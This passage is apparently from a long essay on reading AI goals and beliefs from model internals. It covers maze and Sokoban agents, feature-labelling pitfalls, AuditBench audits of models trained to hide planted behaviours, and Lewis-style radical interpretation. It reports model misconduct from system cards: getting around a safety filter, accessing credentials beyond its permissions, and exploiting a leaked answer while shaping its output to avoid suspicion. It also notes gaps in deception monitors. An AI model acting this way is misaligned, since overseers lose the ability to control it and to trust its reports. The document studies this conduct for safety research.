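The models differ only in the tiny probabilities they assign to wrong labels, which hardly affect the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of predictions differ. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, lengthening the output vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The similarity of the activations, measured with canonical correlation analysis, never rose above 0.001.

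Two image classifiers produced by ordinary training had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but arranged their categories differently. One placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other between automobiles and horses. The CCA score between their representations was 0.55. Their final layers had only two dimensions, which makes such rearrangements easy to see but may also make them more common.

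Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between predictions that gives weight to differences in the logarithms of small probabilities. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. The maximum dissimilarity is 1, so with 4,096 dimensions the bound is useful only if ε is below about 0.00012. In their experiments on artificial data, wider networks had closer predictions by this measure and more similar representations. Larger models may therefore converge in practice, but good performance doesn't guarantee it.

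### What agreement would be evidence of

When models do agree, the world is only one possible cause. Shi and colleagues give a clear example of another. A linear autoencoder compresses an input x to Ex and rebuilds it as WEx. As in a language model's last step, W can undo any invertible change to Ex, so no amount of data can determine which version a network learns. They trained such networks repeatedly, with a fresh sample each time. Without any penalty on the weights, none of the 48 pairs of runs met their standard for agreement on neighbours or distances, at any sample size. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, agreement was reliable once the samples were large enough. Someone who saw only the second group might credit the data for an agreement that depended on the penalty. (Real networks are less tidy. Some image classifiers agreed on neighbours without weight decay,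 contrary to the researchers' prediction.)

Models with more in common also seem to share finer structure. When Shi and colleagues compared models on more images and captions, neighbour overlap fell with each doubling by about a third between a vision model and a language model, by 14% between two vision models, and by less than 1% between two copies of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds. Part of the difference arises because the two Pythia models receive the same captions, while a vision model receives the image. Still, agreement was lowest between the vision model and the language model, the pair with the fewest shared causes that could explain it.

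Even vision and language models are not fully independent, because people choose what to photograph and what to write about it. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for systems that reason as humans do, and that available hardware favours certain designs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that measured similarity depends on the test inputs as well as the models, and that there is no consensus on what the models are converging towards. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when the models differ in data, design and objective, and when it persists on different test inputs.

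If models passed such a test, we would have good evidence that they share a picture of the world, but they could still have different goals. An agent that wants cake and one that wants to avoid it both need to know where the cake is. Huh and colleagues explain convergence by saying that a model of reality is useful for many tasks, which is a reason to expect the same picture in agents with very different goals.

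The scores can show a perfect match between networks with different goals, even when computed on the part of each network that stores preferences. Suppose one agent assigns each item i a value qᵢ, another assigns it −qᵢ, and both choose the item with the highest value. Their preferences are opposite, but (−qᵢ)(−qⱼ) = qᵢqⱼ, so the dot products match and linear CKA is 1.

In this case, behaviour would immediately reveal a difference that the similarity scores can't. Most of the evidence for convergence comes from how models arrange their representations of pictures and captions, which involves no choice of action. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the question to models that predict the results of actions, an area it describes as largely unexplored. Two such models could predict the same result for every action and still belong to agents that choose different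 actions.

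## Attempts to read goals from model internals

Agents with opposite preferences can have identical similarity scores, so a claim about goals has to connect a network's activations to its actions. "This model wants X" can mean that an internal variable steers the model towards X, that the model represents X as a goal (as the reader of a crime novel represents what the thief is after), or that X is the model's own goal. Even in a network that only walks through mazes, one of these can be true when another is false.

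### The cheese and the corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that other researchers had trained by rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right. Three distances, including that from the cheese to the fork between the two routes, predicted the network's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals, depending on context.

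About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each of which works like a coarse map of the maze. Mini and colleagues identified 11 channels that tracked the cheese by looking at these maps. In 200 mazes, they replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. This changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry the cheese's location and a little other information. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network to the matching part of the maze instead of to the real cheese.

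This is good evidence that the network has a variable that represents where the cheese is and steers behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the network wants cheese, because editing the same map would also redirect an agent that avoided cheese. In another experiment, Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by taking the activations in a maze with cheese and subtracting those in the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made the network less likely to go for the cheese, often as if it could no longer see it. Adding the vector had no effect. This fits a vector that only records that cheese is present, since the network already had that information. If the vector measured how much the network wanted cheese, one would expect adding it to make the network keener.

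### Eight choices behind one claim

The maze study involved at least eight analytic choices, and a careful researcher could have made each of them differently.

| Step | One choice in the maze study | Defensible alternative | What might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate goals | the cheese, the top-right corner | moving up and to the right | the "corner" goal may be a direction, not a place |
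| Contrasting inputs | a maze with and without cheese | cheese in two different places | the vector would capture location, not presence |
| Layer | about halfway through | nearer the output | the variable may hold the next move, not the destination |
| Decomposition | whole channels | directions from a sparse dictionary | one direction may replace several channels |
| Label | "tracks the cheese", judged by eye | a score on new mazes | the number of cheese channels may rise or fall |
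| Intervention | a value tuned by hand on one maze | values copied from another maze | the effect may shrink if the tuned value never occurs naturally |
| Test distribution | small mazes | large mazes | retargeting works less well |
| Success bar | better than no edit | as good as moving the cheese | a success becomes a partial success |

Mini and colleagues tried several of the alternatives. On small mazes, their measure of how directly the network heads for a chosen square averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they had not found.

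The first row is the most relevant to what the network wants. The network often stopped short of the corner, and in some mazes it went to neither the corner nor the cheese. "It wants to reach the corner" and "it tends to go up and right" predict different behavior in a maze where the only way to the corner starts with a long detour downwards. Even with only two options at each of eight steps, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible analyses. These may agree, but in Mahale's study of a simpler claim about GPT-2, 73% of pairs disagreed.

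### A plan without its goal

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays the game well although its designers gave it no explicit model of how the game works. They wanted to know whether it plans. They used what they call a pragmatic definition, under which an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Earlier definitions require an explicit world model, so this agent would have failed them regardless of what its activations contained.

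Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent might represent, for each square, the direction from which it will next enter the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Linear probes predicted both much more accurately from the agent's activations than from the raw board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the arrows became more accurate, as one would expect if the agent was still searching for a solution.

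They then built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' vectors to the activations so that the agent would represent the short route as unused and start along the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length.

| Layer | Agent's own route: trained probes | Agent's own route: random vectors | Box's route: trained probes | Box's route: random vectors |
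|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 56% success rate is less impressive when compared with the control, in which random vectors in the same layer succeeded 31.5% of the time. The other differences are large and are strong evidence that the agent has internal plans and follows them. The evidence that it evaluates those plans is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples in which the agent seems to abandon a route that won't work.

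In this experiment, Bush and colleagues assumed they knew the agent's goal. They counted only runs in which the agent still solved the level, so a successful edit changed the agent's route to the goal but not the goal. Finding and editing a representation of the targets instead would leave another ambiguity. If the agent then pushed a box onto an empty square, it might just have been mistaken about where the target was, as the maze network may have been about where the cheese was.

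### How a feature gets its name

In both games, researchers could check an internal variable against the board. In a language model, they usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, so the label can depend on which texts they search.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration that a neuron can appear to respond to different patterns in different collections of text. It studied BERT, a language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they began with dates, and in novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four collections of text, the researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

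They also read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a neuron, a random direction or chance had selected them. Both readers found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets chosen by chance. Finding a pattern was therefore not evidence that a neuron was special. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that similar sentences lie close together in BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will have something in common. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of that space, so the pattern changes from one collection to the next. Someone who labels a feature "deception" after reading web pages may therefore not know what activates it when the model is writing code.

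Newer tests score a label by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other text. Heap and colleagues used this kind of test to compare trained and random networks. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one language model writes the label and another makes the predictions. Some passages are deliberately hard and activate a feature with a similar direction but not the one described. Gerasimov and colleagues found that perfect scores on new text were about 4.5 times as common among features that recurred across training runs as among unstable ones.

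A feature's label can pass testing and still mislead. *DECODE* (2026) discusses feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but fails to activate in some arbitrary cases, where another feature activates instead. Tests of one feature at a time don't detect this, so a monitor that relied on a well-tested "deception" feature could miss some deception. Failing to find a suitable feature also doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, dictionary size or dataset, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

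Rare behaviour is also hard to detect reliably from a feature's activity. Suppose a feature is active in 90% of deceptive transcripts and 5% of honest ones, and one transcript in a thousand is deceptive. Then fewer than 2% of the transcripts where it is active will be deceptive.

### Whose goal is it?

A language model has to represent many goals that aren't its own. To continue a story about a con artist, or to help a user plan a surprise party, it has to track what those people want and whom they are misleading. So a feature for deception may be active because of a character, a user or a document.

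Anthropic ran into this problem in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks. A feature labelled "fraud/deception" was active during harmless roleplay. Anthropic suggested that the model might have been checking whether the roleplay was deceptive, but could not rule out that the model regarded it as deceptive. The label may also be too narrow, since many of the texts that activated the feature most strongly involved someone with a false identity, which occurs in both scams and roleplay.

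In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched the web, received fake news reports that Anthropic had shut down its interpretability team, and did not mention them to the user. One active feature represented ignoring prompt injections, which are instructions or claims planted in a model's input to manipulate it. Another represented "holding back one's true thoughts". Anthropic concluded that the model had recognised the reports as planted and also regarded its silence as a kind of concealment. A researcher who had looked for only one of these features would have reported only one motive, either caution or concealment.

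### Motives in system cards

By February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic was experimenting with interpretability methods as tools for investigating a model's behaviour. Two months later, its system card for Claude Mythos Preview described a much larger effort. An automated system found sparse dictionary features for a list of concepts chosen in advance, such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring). It flagged training transcripts in which these features were unusually active. Another system, based on Claude, grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. So the judgement that a feature reflected the model's own conduct rather than a character's came from this second system and the people who reviewed its results.

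Anthropic also used an "activation verbalizer", a version of the model it had trained to describe activations in words. Anthropic warns that the verbalizer can invent details, but regards repeated mentions of a concept as solid evidence that the activations represent it.

These tools sometimes gave conflicting results. In one episode, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model planned to leave a place where the user could add the setting later. Features for policy violation and secrecy were active, but the verbalizer's output described the model as considering its workaround legitimate. Anthropic reconciled the two by interpreting the features more narrowly, as showing that the model was getting around a check but not that it thought this was wrong.

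That is reasonable, but Anthropic interpreted a similar feature more generously in another episode. Because of a bug, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active, and Anthropic wrote that the model represented ignoring the restriction as morally wrong. The feature could equally have recorded that the situation resembled ones in which people feel guilty. In a third episode, the model lacked the credentials for a task and tried to extract them from another program's memory. Anthropic was more careful here, suggesting that the model's desire to achieve the user's goal had outweighed its assessment of the risk, but marking this as speculation.

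Steering experiments, which strengthen or weaken a feature and observe what the model does, give better evidence of a causal role, but that role may not be simple. In the credentials episode, strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model search less because it refused to continue. Weakening the feature had the same effect because the model kept to ordinary methods. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased misbehaviour and further strengthening reduced it. Anthropic suggests that the feature carries both the idea of the action and a negative connotation. A researcher who tried only one strength could have concluded that the feature promotes misbehaviour or that it suppresses it, depending on the strength chosen.

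The card's most convincing attribution of a motive relies mainly on what the model wrote. The model accidentally saw an answer it was not supposed to read and submitted it. It also widened its stated margin of error, writing that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion were active, which is consistent with that motive, but the motive was already clear from the text.

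In June 2026, the summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 went further, stating that, according to interpretability analyses, the model "is aware" that some of its reckless actions are transgressive. Features like those in the earlier card would support the weaker claim that the model represents such actions as transgressive. Whether representing them this way amounts to awareness depends on what else a belief requires.

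### Audits with an answer key

In these episodes, nobody knew the model's real motive from another source, so nobody could say how often such readings are right. One solution is to plant an objective and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model they had trained to pursue reward hacking and to hide it. Three of four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the teams needed the model's internals to find it. The same teams also can't repeat the test once they know the answer.

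Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models to audit. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They trained some models on demonstrations of the behaviour and others on documents describing it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

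With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which didn't use the model's internals, raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many opening passages for the audited model to continue. Tools that used internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but made results slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession. Steering the model towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have.

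Internals did help the agent detect one model's bias against AI regulation. It succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 8 of 16 when it could also see sparse dictionary features, which pointed it towards AI policy. However, two tools that didn't use internals succeeded in 15 of 16. The model was also among the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop their tools, so this wasn't a test on new material. For another behaviour, cheating on programming tests, the features pointed directly to programming problems, but the agent never thought of the right hypothesis.

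### From planted goals to natural ones

Success in these audits may not carry over to goals that arise during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, whereas a goal that develops gradually may be more diffuse. Even among planted behaviours, the average success rate ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on the training method, and nobody knows which method best resembles ordinary training.

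The benchmark also provides little evidence about false alarms. Every model had a planted behaviour, and the agent was not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth was right. An auditor of a real model needs to know how often the same procedure would find a sinister goal in a harmless model. This is hard to measure because, as Sheshadri and colleagues note, the models may already have had odd behaviours that nobody planted, so some of the "wrong" guesses may have been correct.

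The answer key describes behaviours that the researchers trained into the models and confirmed they show, but it doesn't establish why the models show them. An agent that guesses "it flatters users" is right whether the model wants to please people or has only learned a style. A model's goals can also differ from what it was trained to do. The answer key for the maze network would have been "reach the cheese", which is only part of what it learned to do.

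Some of these problems have practical remedies. Before looking at the activations, researchers can register all eight choices and the results that would make them give up their hypothesis. They can include untouched models in their audits. They can also compare each intervention with a random one, as Bush's team did. When Anthropic suppressed features related to being tested, Claude Opus 4.5 misbehaved slightly more in automated audits, but suppressing random features had a similar, weaker effect.

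A second team would provide a stronger check if it chose its own candidate goals, dictionaries and labelling models instead of rerunning the first team's code, because it would share fewer of the first team's assumptions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a 2026 critique, objects that the model's evaluators came largely from its own family, so their agreement may reflect what they have in common.

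The most demanding test of an account of a model's goals based on its internals is whether it predicts behaviour in new situations better than a forecast based on behaviour alone. In the maze, three distances predicted the network's choice 82.4% of the time, so an account that draws on its activations should exceed that figure. For a language model, the new situations would have to include real use. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that evaluations and real use seem largely distinguishable in the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5. If a model pursued a goal only in real use, an account that left the goal out could still predict its behaviour in every evaluation.

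## Interpreting activations as beliefs and desires

A researcher who says what a model wants also has to say what it believes, because the same desire leads to different actions under different beliefs. An agent that wants cake walks left only if it thinks the cake is on the left. Philosophers have long asked whether the physical facts about a creature determine both its beliefs and its desires.

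### Karl and the physical facts

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about his mind. She knows how each part of his body moves, what has happened to him and what he would do in other circumstances. From this she must work out what he believes, desires and means by his words. A researcher who can record every activation in a network and swap any value is much closer to the position of Lewis's interpreter than to that of Davidson's, who has only behaviour to go on.

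Physical facts don't mention beliefs, so the interpreter needs principles that connect the two. Lewis proposed six, all drawn from common sense.

| Principle | What it requires of an interpretation of Karl | Applied to a network |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | he believes and wants roughly what we would in his place | reasonable for simple beliefs, risky for goals |
| Rationalization | his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does | applies once someone has decided what counts as an action |
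| Truthfulness | he tries to speak truly and expects others to do the same | doubtful if the model may deceive |
| Manifestation | what he can be brought to say usually reflects his beliefs | doubtful for the same reason |
| Generativity | finite and fairly simple rules give the meanings of his sentences | by analogy, counts against reading activations with a lookup table |
| Triangle | his attitudes are the same in his language and in ours | applies to a model's text once we can translate it |

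Charity is the most troublesome of these. Lewis quotes Davidson's aim of finding Karl "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". In Lewis's own version, Karl should share roughly our way of learning from evidence and our basic values, but may have reached different conclusions because he has seen different things. This is sensible for a human being, but a network may have acquired quite different values in training. An interpreter who assumed that it shared ours would call a dangerous model well-meaning whenever a harmless reading was available. Charity about simple beliefs is safer, since a network that was usually wrong about its surroundings would probably have done badly in training.

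None of the six principles mentions the inside of Karl's head. On Lewis's view, internal states matter because of their typical causes and effects. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, compares the contents of beliefs to the numbers on a temperature scale, which people use to keep track of how temperatures relate to one another. In the same way, describing a state as the belief that it is raining gives its place in a network of causes. More data about activations will therefore help an interpreter only if she can use them to learn about the state's place in that network.

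### Two units and a piece of cake

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with a piece of cake at one end. It has two internal units, u₁ and u₂, each of which is +1 or −1, and its action is their product:

a = u₁ × u₂, where +1 means going right and −1 means going left.

The obvious reading treats u₁ as a belief b, with +1 for "the cake is on the right", and u₂ as a desire d, with +1 for wanting the cake and −1 for wanting to avoid it. But we can reverse both labels, so that b′ = −u₁ and d′ = −u₂. Then

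b′ × d′ = (−u₁)(−u₂) = u₁ × u₂ = a.

| u₁, u₂ | Action | Obvious reading | Reversed reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | right | thinks the cake is on the right, wants it | thinks it is on the left, avoids it |
| −1, +1 | left | thinks the cake is on the left, wants it | thinks it is on the right, avoids it |
| +1, −1 | left | thinks the cake is on the right, avoids it | thinks it is on the left, wants it |
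| −1, −1 | right | thinks the cake is on the left, avoids it | thinks it is on the right, wants it |

Armstrong and Mindermann's cake-hater had to be irrational, because it walked towards something it hated. Here the agent is rational on both readings, so we can't use the Rationalization Principle to choose between them.

Interventions can't distinguish the two readings either. If a researcher sets u₁ to some value v, the agent does v × u₂. Under the reversed reading, this sets the belief to −v, and the predicted action is (−v)(−u₂), which is the same. The same is true of edits to u₂ or to both units, so both readings have an IIA of 100%. A reading that reverses only one label predicts the opposite action and fails every time. Multiplication doesn't depend on order, so u₁ could also be the desire and u₂ the belief, with both signs kept or both reversed. Four readings therefore pass every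 swap.

Suppose we connect u₁ to a camera, so that it is +1 when the cake is on the right and −1 when the cake is on the left, while u₂ doesn't depend on where the cake is. Beliefs about location should respond to evidence about location, so u₁ must be the belief, but its sign can still be read in two ways. On the reversed reading, the agent thinks the cake is on the left exactly when the camera shows it on the right, so it is always wrong. Elliott quotes a rule from Lewis's later work that excludes this reading. The rule is that a state that round things typically cause is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round. By the same rule, u₁ = +1 is the belief that the cake is on the right. Since b is always +1 or −1, d = a × b, so fixing the belief also fixes the desire.

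The camera alone doesn't rule out the reversed reading, which also correctly predicts every experiment with the camera if we accept that the agent always misreads it. The principle that beliefs normally fit their causes does rule it out, but no measurement of the activations could supply that principle. The assumption is modest, though, since it is hard to see what would make a state the belief that the cake is on the left if it occurs only when the cake is on the right.

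The activations still gave the researcher information that behavior alone might not have. If u₂ had been +1 throughout, an observer would only have seen the agent walk to the cake, which a simple reflex would also produce. Looking inside revealed one variable that tracks the cake and a separate one that determines whether the agent approaches or avoids it. The researcher had to get the camera's connection to the cake, and the principle about belief, from outside the activations.

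Lewis would have expected such a constraint to turn up. He thought that if two substantially different interpretations ever fitted all the known constraints perfectly, this would only prove that we had not yet found them all. But he accepted indeterminacy where no interpretation fits perfectly and several compromises are equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. The maze-solving network, which sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, may be more like the thief than like the agent in the corridor.

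### Probabilities and utilities

Reversing two signs is a simple case of a more general problem. In decision theory, an option is valued by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its utility, or how desirable it is. Lewis and Davidson both drew on Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, point out that in this version an agent's preferences determine only these products.

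For example, take any agent whose utilities are all above −2, on a scale where something certain to be true has utility 0. Replace each probability p and utility u with

p′ = p(1 + u/2) and u′ = u/(1 + u/2).

The product doesn't change, and neither does the order of the utilities, so the agent prefers the same things as before.

| | Probability and utility, first reading | Probability and utility, second reading | Product on both |
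|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition X | 0.30 and 2 | 0.60 and 1 | 0.60 |
| Proposition Y | 0.35 and 1 | 0.525 and 0.67 | 0.35 |

The agent thinks Y is more likely than X under the first interpretation and less likely under the second, and we can't tell from its preferences which interpretation is right.

Other versions of the theory avoid this problem but raise others. Leonard Savage's version gives a unique set of probabilities only if the agent has preferences about impossible acts, such as one with the same outcome whether or not a meteorite wipes out humanity. James Joyce's version takes judgements of what is more likely as a separate input, which an interpreter cannot work out from preferences. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson conclude that an interpreter who starts from physical facts cannot succeed with any of these theories.

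This conclusion may be too strong for networks. Someone who observes only choices can't find Joyce's extra ingredient, but a researcher might find it in the activations if she can identify the network's probabilities by their causes. Elliott also thinks that basing Lewis's theory on theorems about preference misunderstands it. Lewis's interpreter uses causes as well as choices, as we did when we connected the camera.

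### A log of a model's thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) applies Lewis's project to AI by trying to work out a system's propositional attitudes from its computational states and relevant facts about its environment. A propositional attitude is a state such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. He proposes "thought logging", in which a second system would record these attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move will probably win, and then the goal of making that move.

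A log of a model's beliefs and desires needs more than a list of active concepts. If the features for "kill" and "humans" are active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even when we know the whole proposition, the model might believe it, want it to be true or just be supposing it.

Suppose a dictionary shows features for "users", "trust" and "developers". They could form "users trust developers" or "developers trust users", and either could be negated, which gives four propositions. With three possible attitudes (belief, desire and supposition) there are 12 readings, and if the attitude may belong to the model or to a character it is writing about, there are 24. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues (2024) on how models bind concepts together, for example by marking that Greg goes with Italy. This could rule out some of the rival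 propositions, but it wouldn't show whether the model believes that Greg lives in Italy or wants him to.

A log could also become too long because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, and so has infinitely many beliefs. This problem is less worrying because the beliefs are all compatible, so they make the log unmanageable but not ambiguous. Chalmers suggests recording only attitudes that are currently active or that matter most, but shortening the log wouldn't help to choose between the 24 rival readings.

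The number of rival interpretations also depends on how freely a researcher may map activations to variables. Geiger and colleagues warn that looser rules may admit too many claims about representation, because a state's content depends partly on its role in an algorithm. If a network counts as implementing every algorithm for its task under unrestricted mapping, it may also count as having the beliefs that go with each one.

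### Tests for belief and for desire

According to Chalmers, most theories of mental content rely on information, use or both. A state carries information about something if the two are correlated under the relevant conditions. Its use is the effect it has on later processing and behaviour. Chalmers reports that, for a state to count as a representation, Jacqueline Harding also requires that it be able to misrepresent.

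The unit u₁ meets all three conditions if the agent's camera sometimes fails. It correlates with the position of the cake, changing it turns the agent round, and the agent goes the wrong way when the camera fails. But the reversed reading also meets them. A unit that is +1 when the cake is on the right carries just as much information about whether the cake is on the left. If the camera fails one time in ten, the agent is wrong 10% of the time under the obvious reading and 90% of the time under the reversed one. Both readings allow misrepresentation, so we still need charity to choose between them.

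Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose stricter standards in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). Beliefs should be mostly accurate, at least where one would expect the model to know the answer. The reversed reading would fail this standard. Beliefs should also be coherent, so that a model doesn't treat a claim and its negation as both likely. The model should represent them uniformly across subjects such as geography and arithmetic, and it should use them.

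An experiment that Chalmers describes shows why use alone is too weak a test for belief. Researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then advised people to fly to Rome to see it. But when prompted to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome, the model didn't name the Eiffel Tower. The edited state influenced what the model wrote but was less coherent with the rest of its output than a belief should be.

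Such a list is harder to write for desires. A desire for cake can be frustrated but not false, and it needn't correlate with the presence of cake, because people want things they don't have. Researchers can train a probe for beliefs about a board game by checking the board, but Chalmers notes that probes don't obviously extend to goals unless researchers already have independent information about what the goals are.

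Three of the four standards have rough counterparts for desires. A desire should be coherent with the agent's other desires, so that the agent doesn't prefer cake to fruit, fruit to bread and bread to cake. It should be uniform, so that the same variable makes the agent open a door, pull a lever or ask for help, whichever will get it the cake. And it should be used in the right way, so that it leads to whatever action the agent believes will satisfy it. We could test this by changing the belief while holding the desire fixed. In the corridor, setting u₁ to −1 should make an agent that wants cake go left.

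The missing standard is accuracy, which excluded the reversed reading of u₁. For u₂, the researcher has to determine the belief first and then calculate the desire, d = a × b, so a mistake about the belief becomes a mistake about the desire. A researcher can make the same mistake with a language model. If the model inserts a security flaw into a program, it might want to do harm, or it might believe that the user is preparing an exercise on finding flaws.

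### Kripke's adding machine

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke questioned whether any fact about how a person has used "plus" makes it true that she means addition by it. Suppose she has never added numbers as large as 57. All her answers then fit both addition and "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise.

Kripke argued that opening up a calculator wouldn't settle which function it computes. A machine can handle only finitely many numbers, while addition covers infinitely many. Its parts can also break, and whether we call a given output a mistake depends on which function we think the machine is computing. Its designer may have intended it to add, but that intention isn't part of the machine, and Kripke's question applies to it too.

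Part of this argument has little force against networks with fixed weights. A researcher can run the network on 57 and see whether it returns 5, and she may not care what function it would compute on inputs too long for it to receive. The point about mistakes is more serious. If a network adds numbers correctly up to ten digits and then goes wrong, it could be adding badly or computing some other function perfectly. If the activations show a procedure for carrying digits that fails at the eleventh, it is reasonable to call the network a faulty adder, but the word "fails" already assumes that the procedure's aim is the correct sum.

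Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, suggested one source for such a standard. He imagined a defective calculator of a mass-produced model. In the normal ones, a certain hardware state stores a certain number in register 17. Lewis held that the same state stores the same number in the defective calculator, even if it no longer has its usual effects there, because a state's content depends on the role it normally plays in things of that kind.

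It is hard to decide which kind a network belongs to. If a company trains a model further and changes what one of its feature directions does, we could compare the new model with the original and call the new behaviour a fault. Or we could treat the new model as its own kind, in which case the direction may have a new content. Lewis accepted that a person's attitudes may be indeterminate if different choices of kind give conflicting answers. The choice also affects which goals we attribute to a network. The maze network looks like it pursues cheese imperfectly if we judge it by its training reward, but perhaps like it pursues several goals successfully if we judge it by its own behaviour.

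### Putnam's permutation

Hilary Putnam's argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) is about what the parts of a representation refer to. A round room, for example, might have doors A, B and C, where A comes after C. A network has an internal name for each door and a marker F, which we read as "has cake behind it". When the cake is behind B, the network applies F to its second name, n₂.

| Part of the network | Ordinary reading | Permuted reading |
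|---|---|---|
| n₁, n₂, n₃ | A, B, C | B, C, A |
| F | has cake behind it | comes just after a door with cake behind it |
| F applied to n₂ | B has cake behind it | C comes just after a door with cake behind it |

The two readings in the last row are true in exactly the same situations, as are those for the other two doors. Putnam showed how to construct such alternative readings for a whole language. Connecting a camera helped to choose between readings in the corridor, but it doesn't help here because the state correlates equally well with both contents. The principle of charity doesn't help either, because the network is right equally often under both readings.

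Some of this indeterminacy is harmless. Lewis granted in 1974 that the truth conditions of whole sentences don't determine what their parts mean. If a researcher wants to know where the network thinks the cake is, she gets the answer "door B" on either reading. The difference matters more if she wants to label F by itself, as people do with the features of a sparse dictionary.

A natural objection is that F is about cake because cake causes it. If we brick up door C, the network will still apply F to n₂ when the cake is behind B, although there is no longer a door C. Putnam replied that a theory of causes is just more theory, which we could reinterpret in the same way. Lewis answered in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that an interpretation must fit the causal relation itself, not just make a sentence about it true. His answer seems right for networks, because the researcher describes the network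 from outside in a language she already understands. However, an opponent could add a clause to the permuted reading to cover the bricked-up door, and another for each new experiment.

### Natural candidates

Lewis replied to such contrived readings that some contents are better candidates than others, whatever the interpreter's interests. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he argued that some properties are more natural than others because the things that share them really resemble one another. Green is more natural than "green if examined before 2030, otherwise blue". On his view, when two interpretations fit the facts equally well, the one with more natural contents is correct. This favours addition over quaddition and "has cake behind it" over its rival.

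Critics can object that this assumes what it needs to prove, since we are likely to think our own categories are the natural ones. A network may classify images by textures that people barely notice, and a researcher who looked only for human categories would misdescribe it. Lewis could reply that naturalness depends on real similarity, not human habits, but we then need a way to measure naturalness. If we measure it by how briefly a property can be defined, the result depends on the language we use for the definition, just as the complexity of rewards and planners did.

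Naturalness also can't rule out the reversed reading in the corridor, because "the cake is on the left" is as natural a belief as "the cake is on the right", and avoiding cake is about as natural a goal as seeking it.

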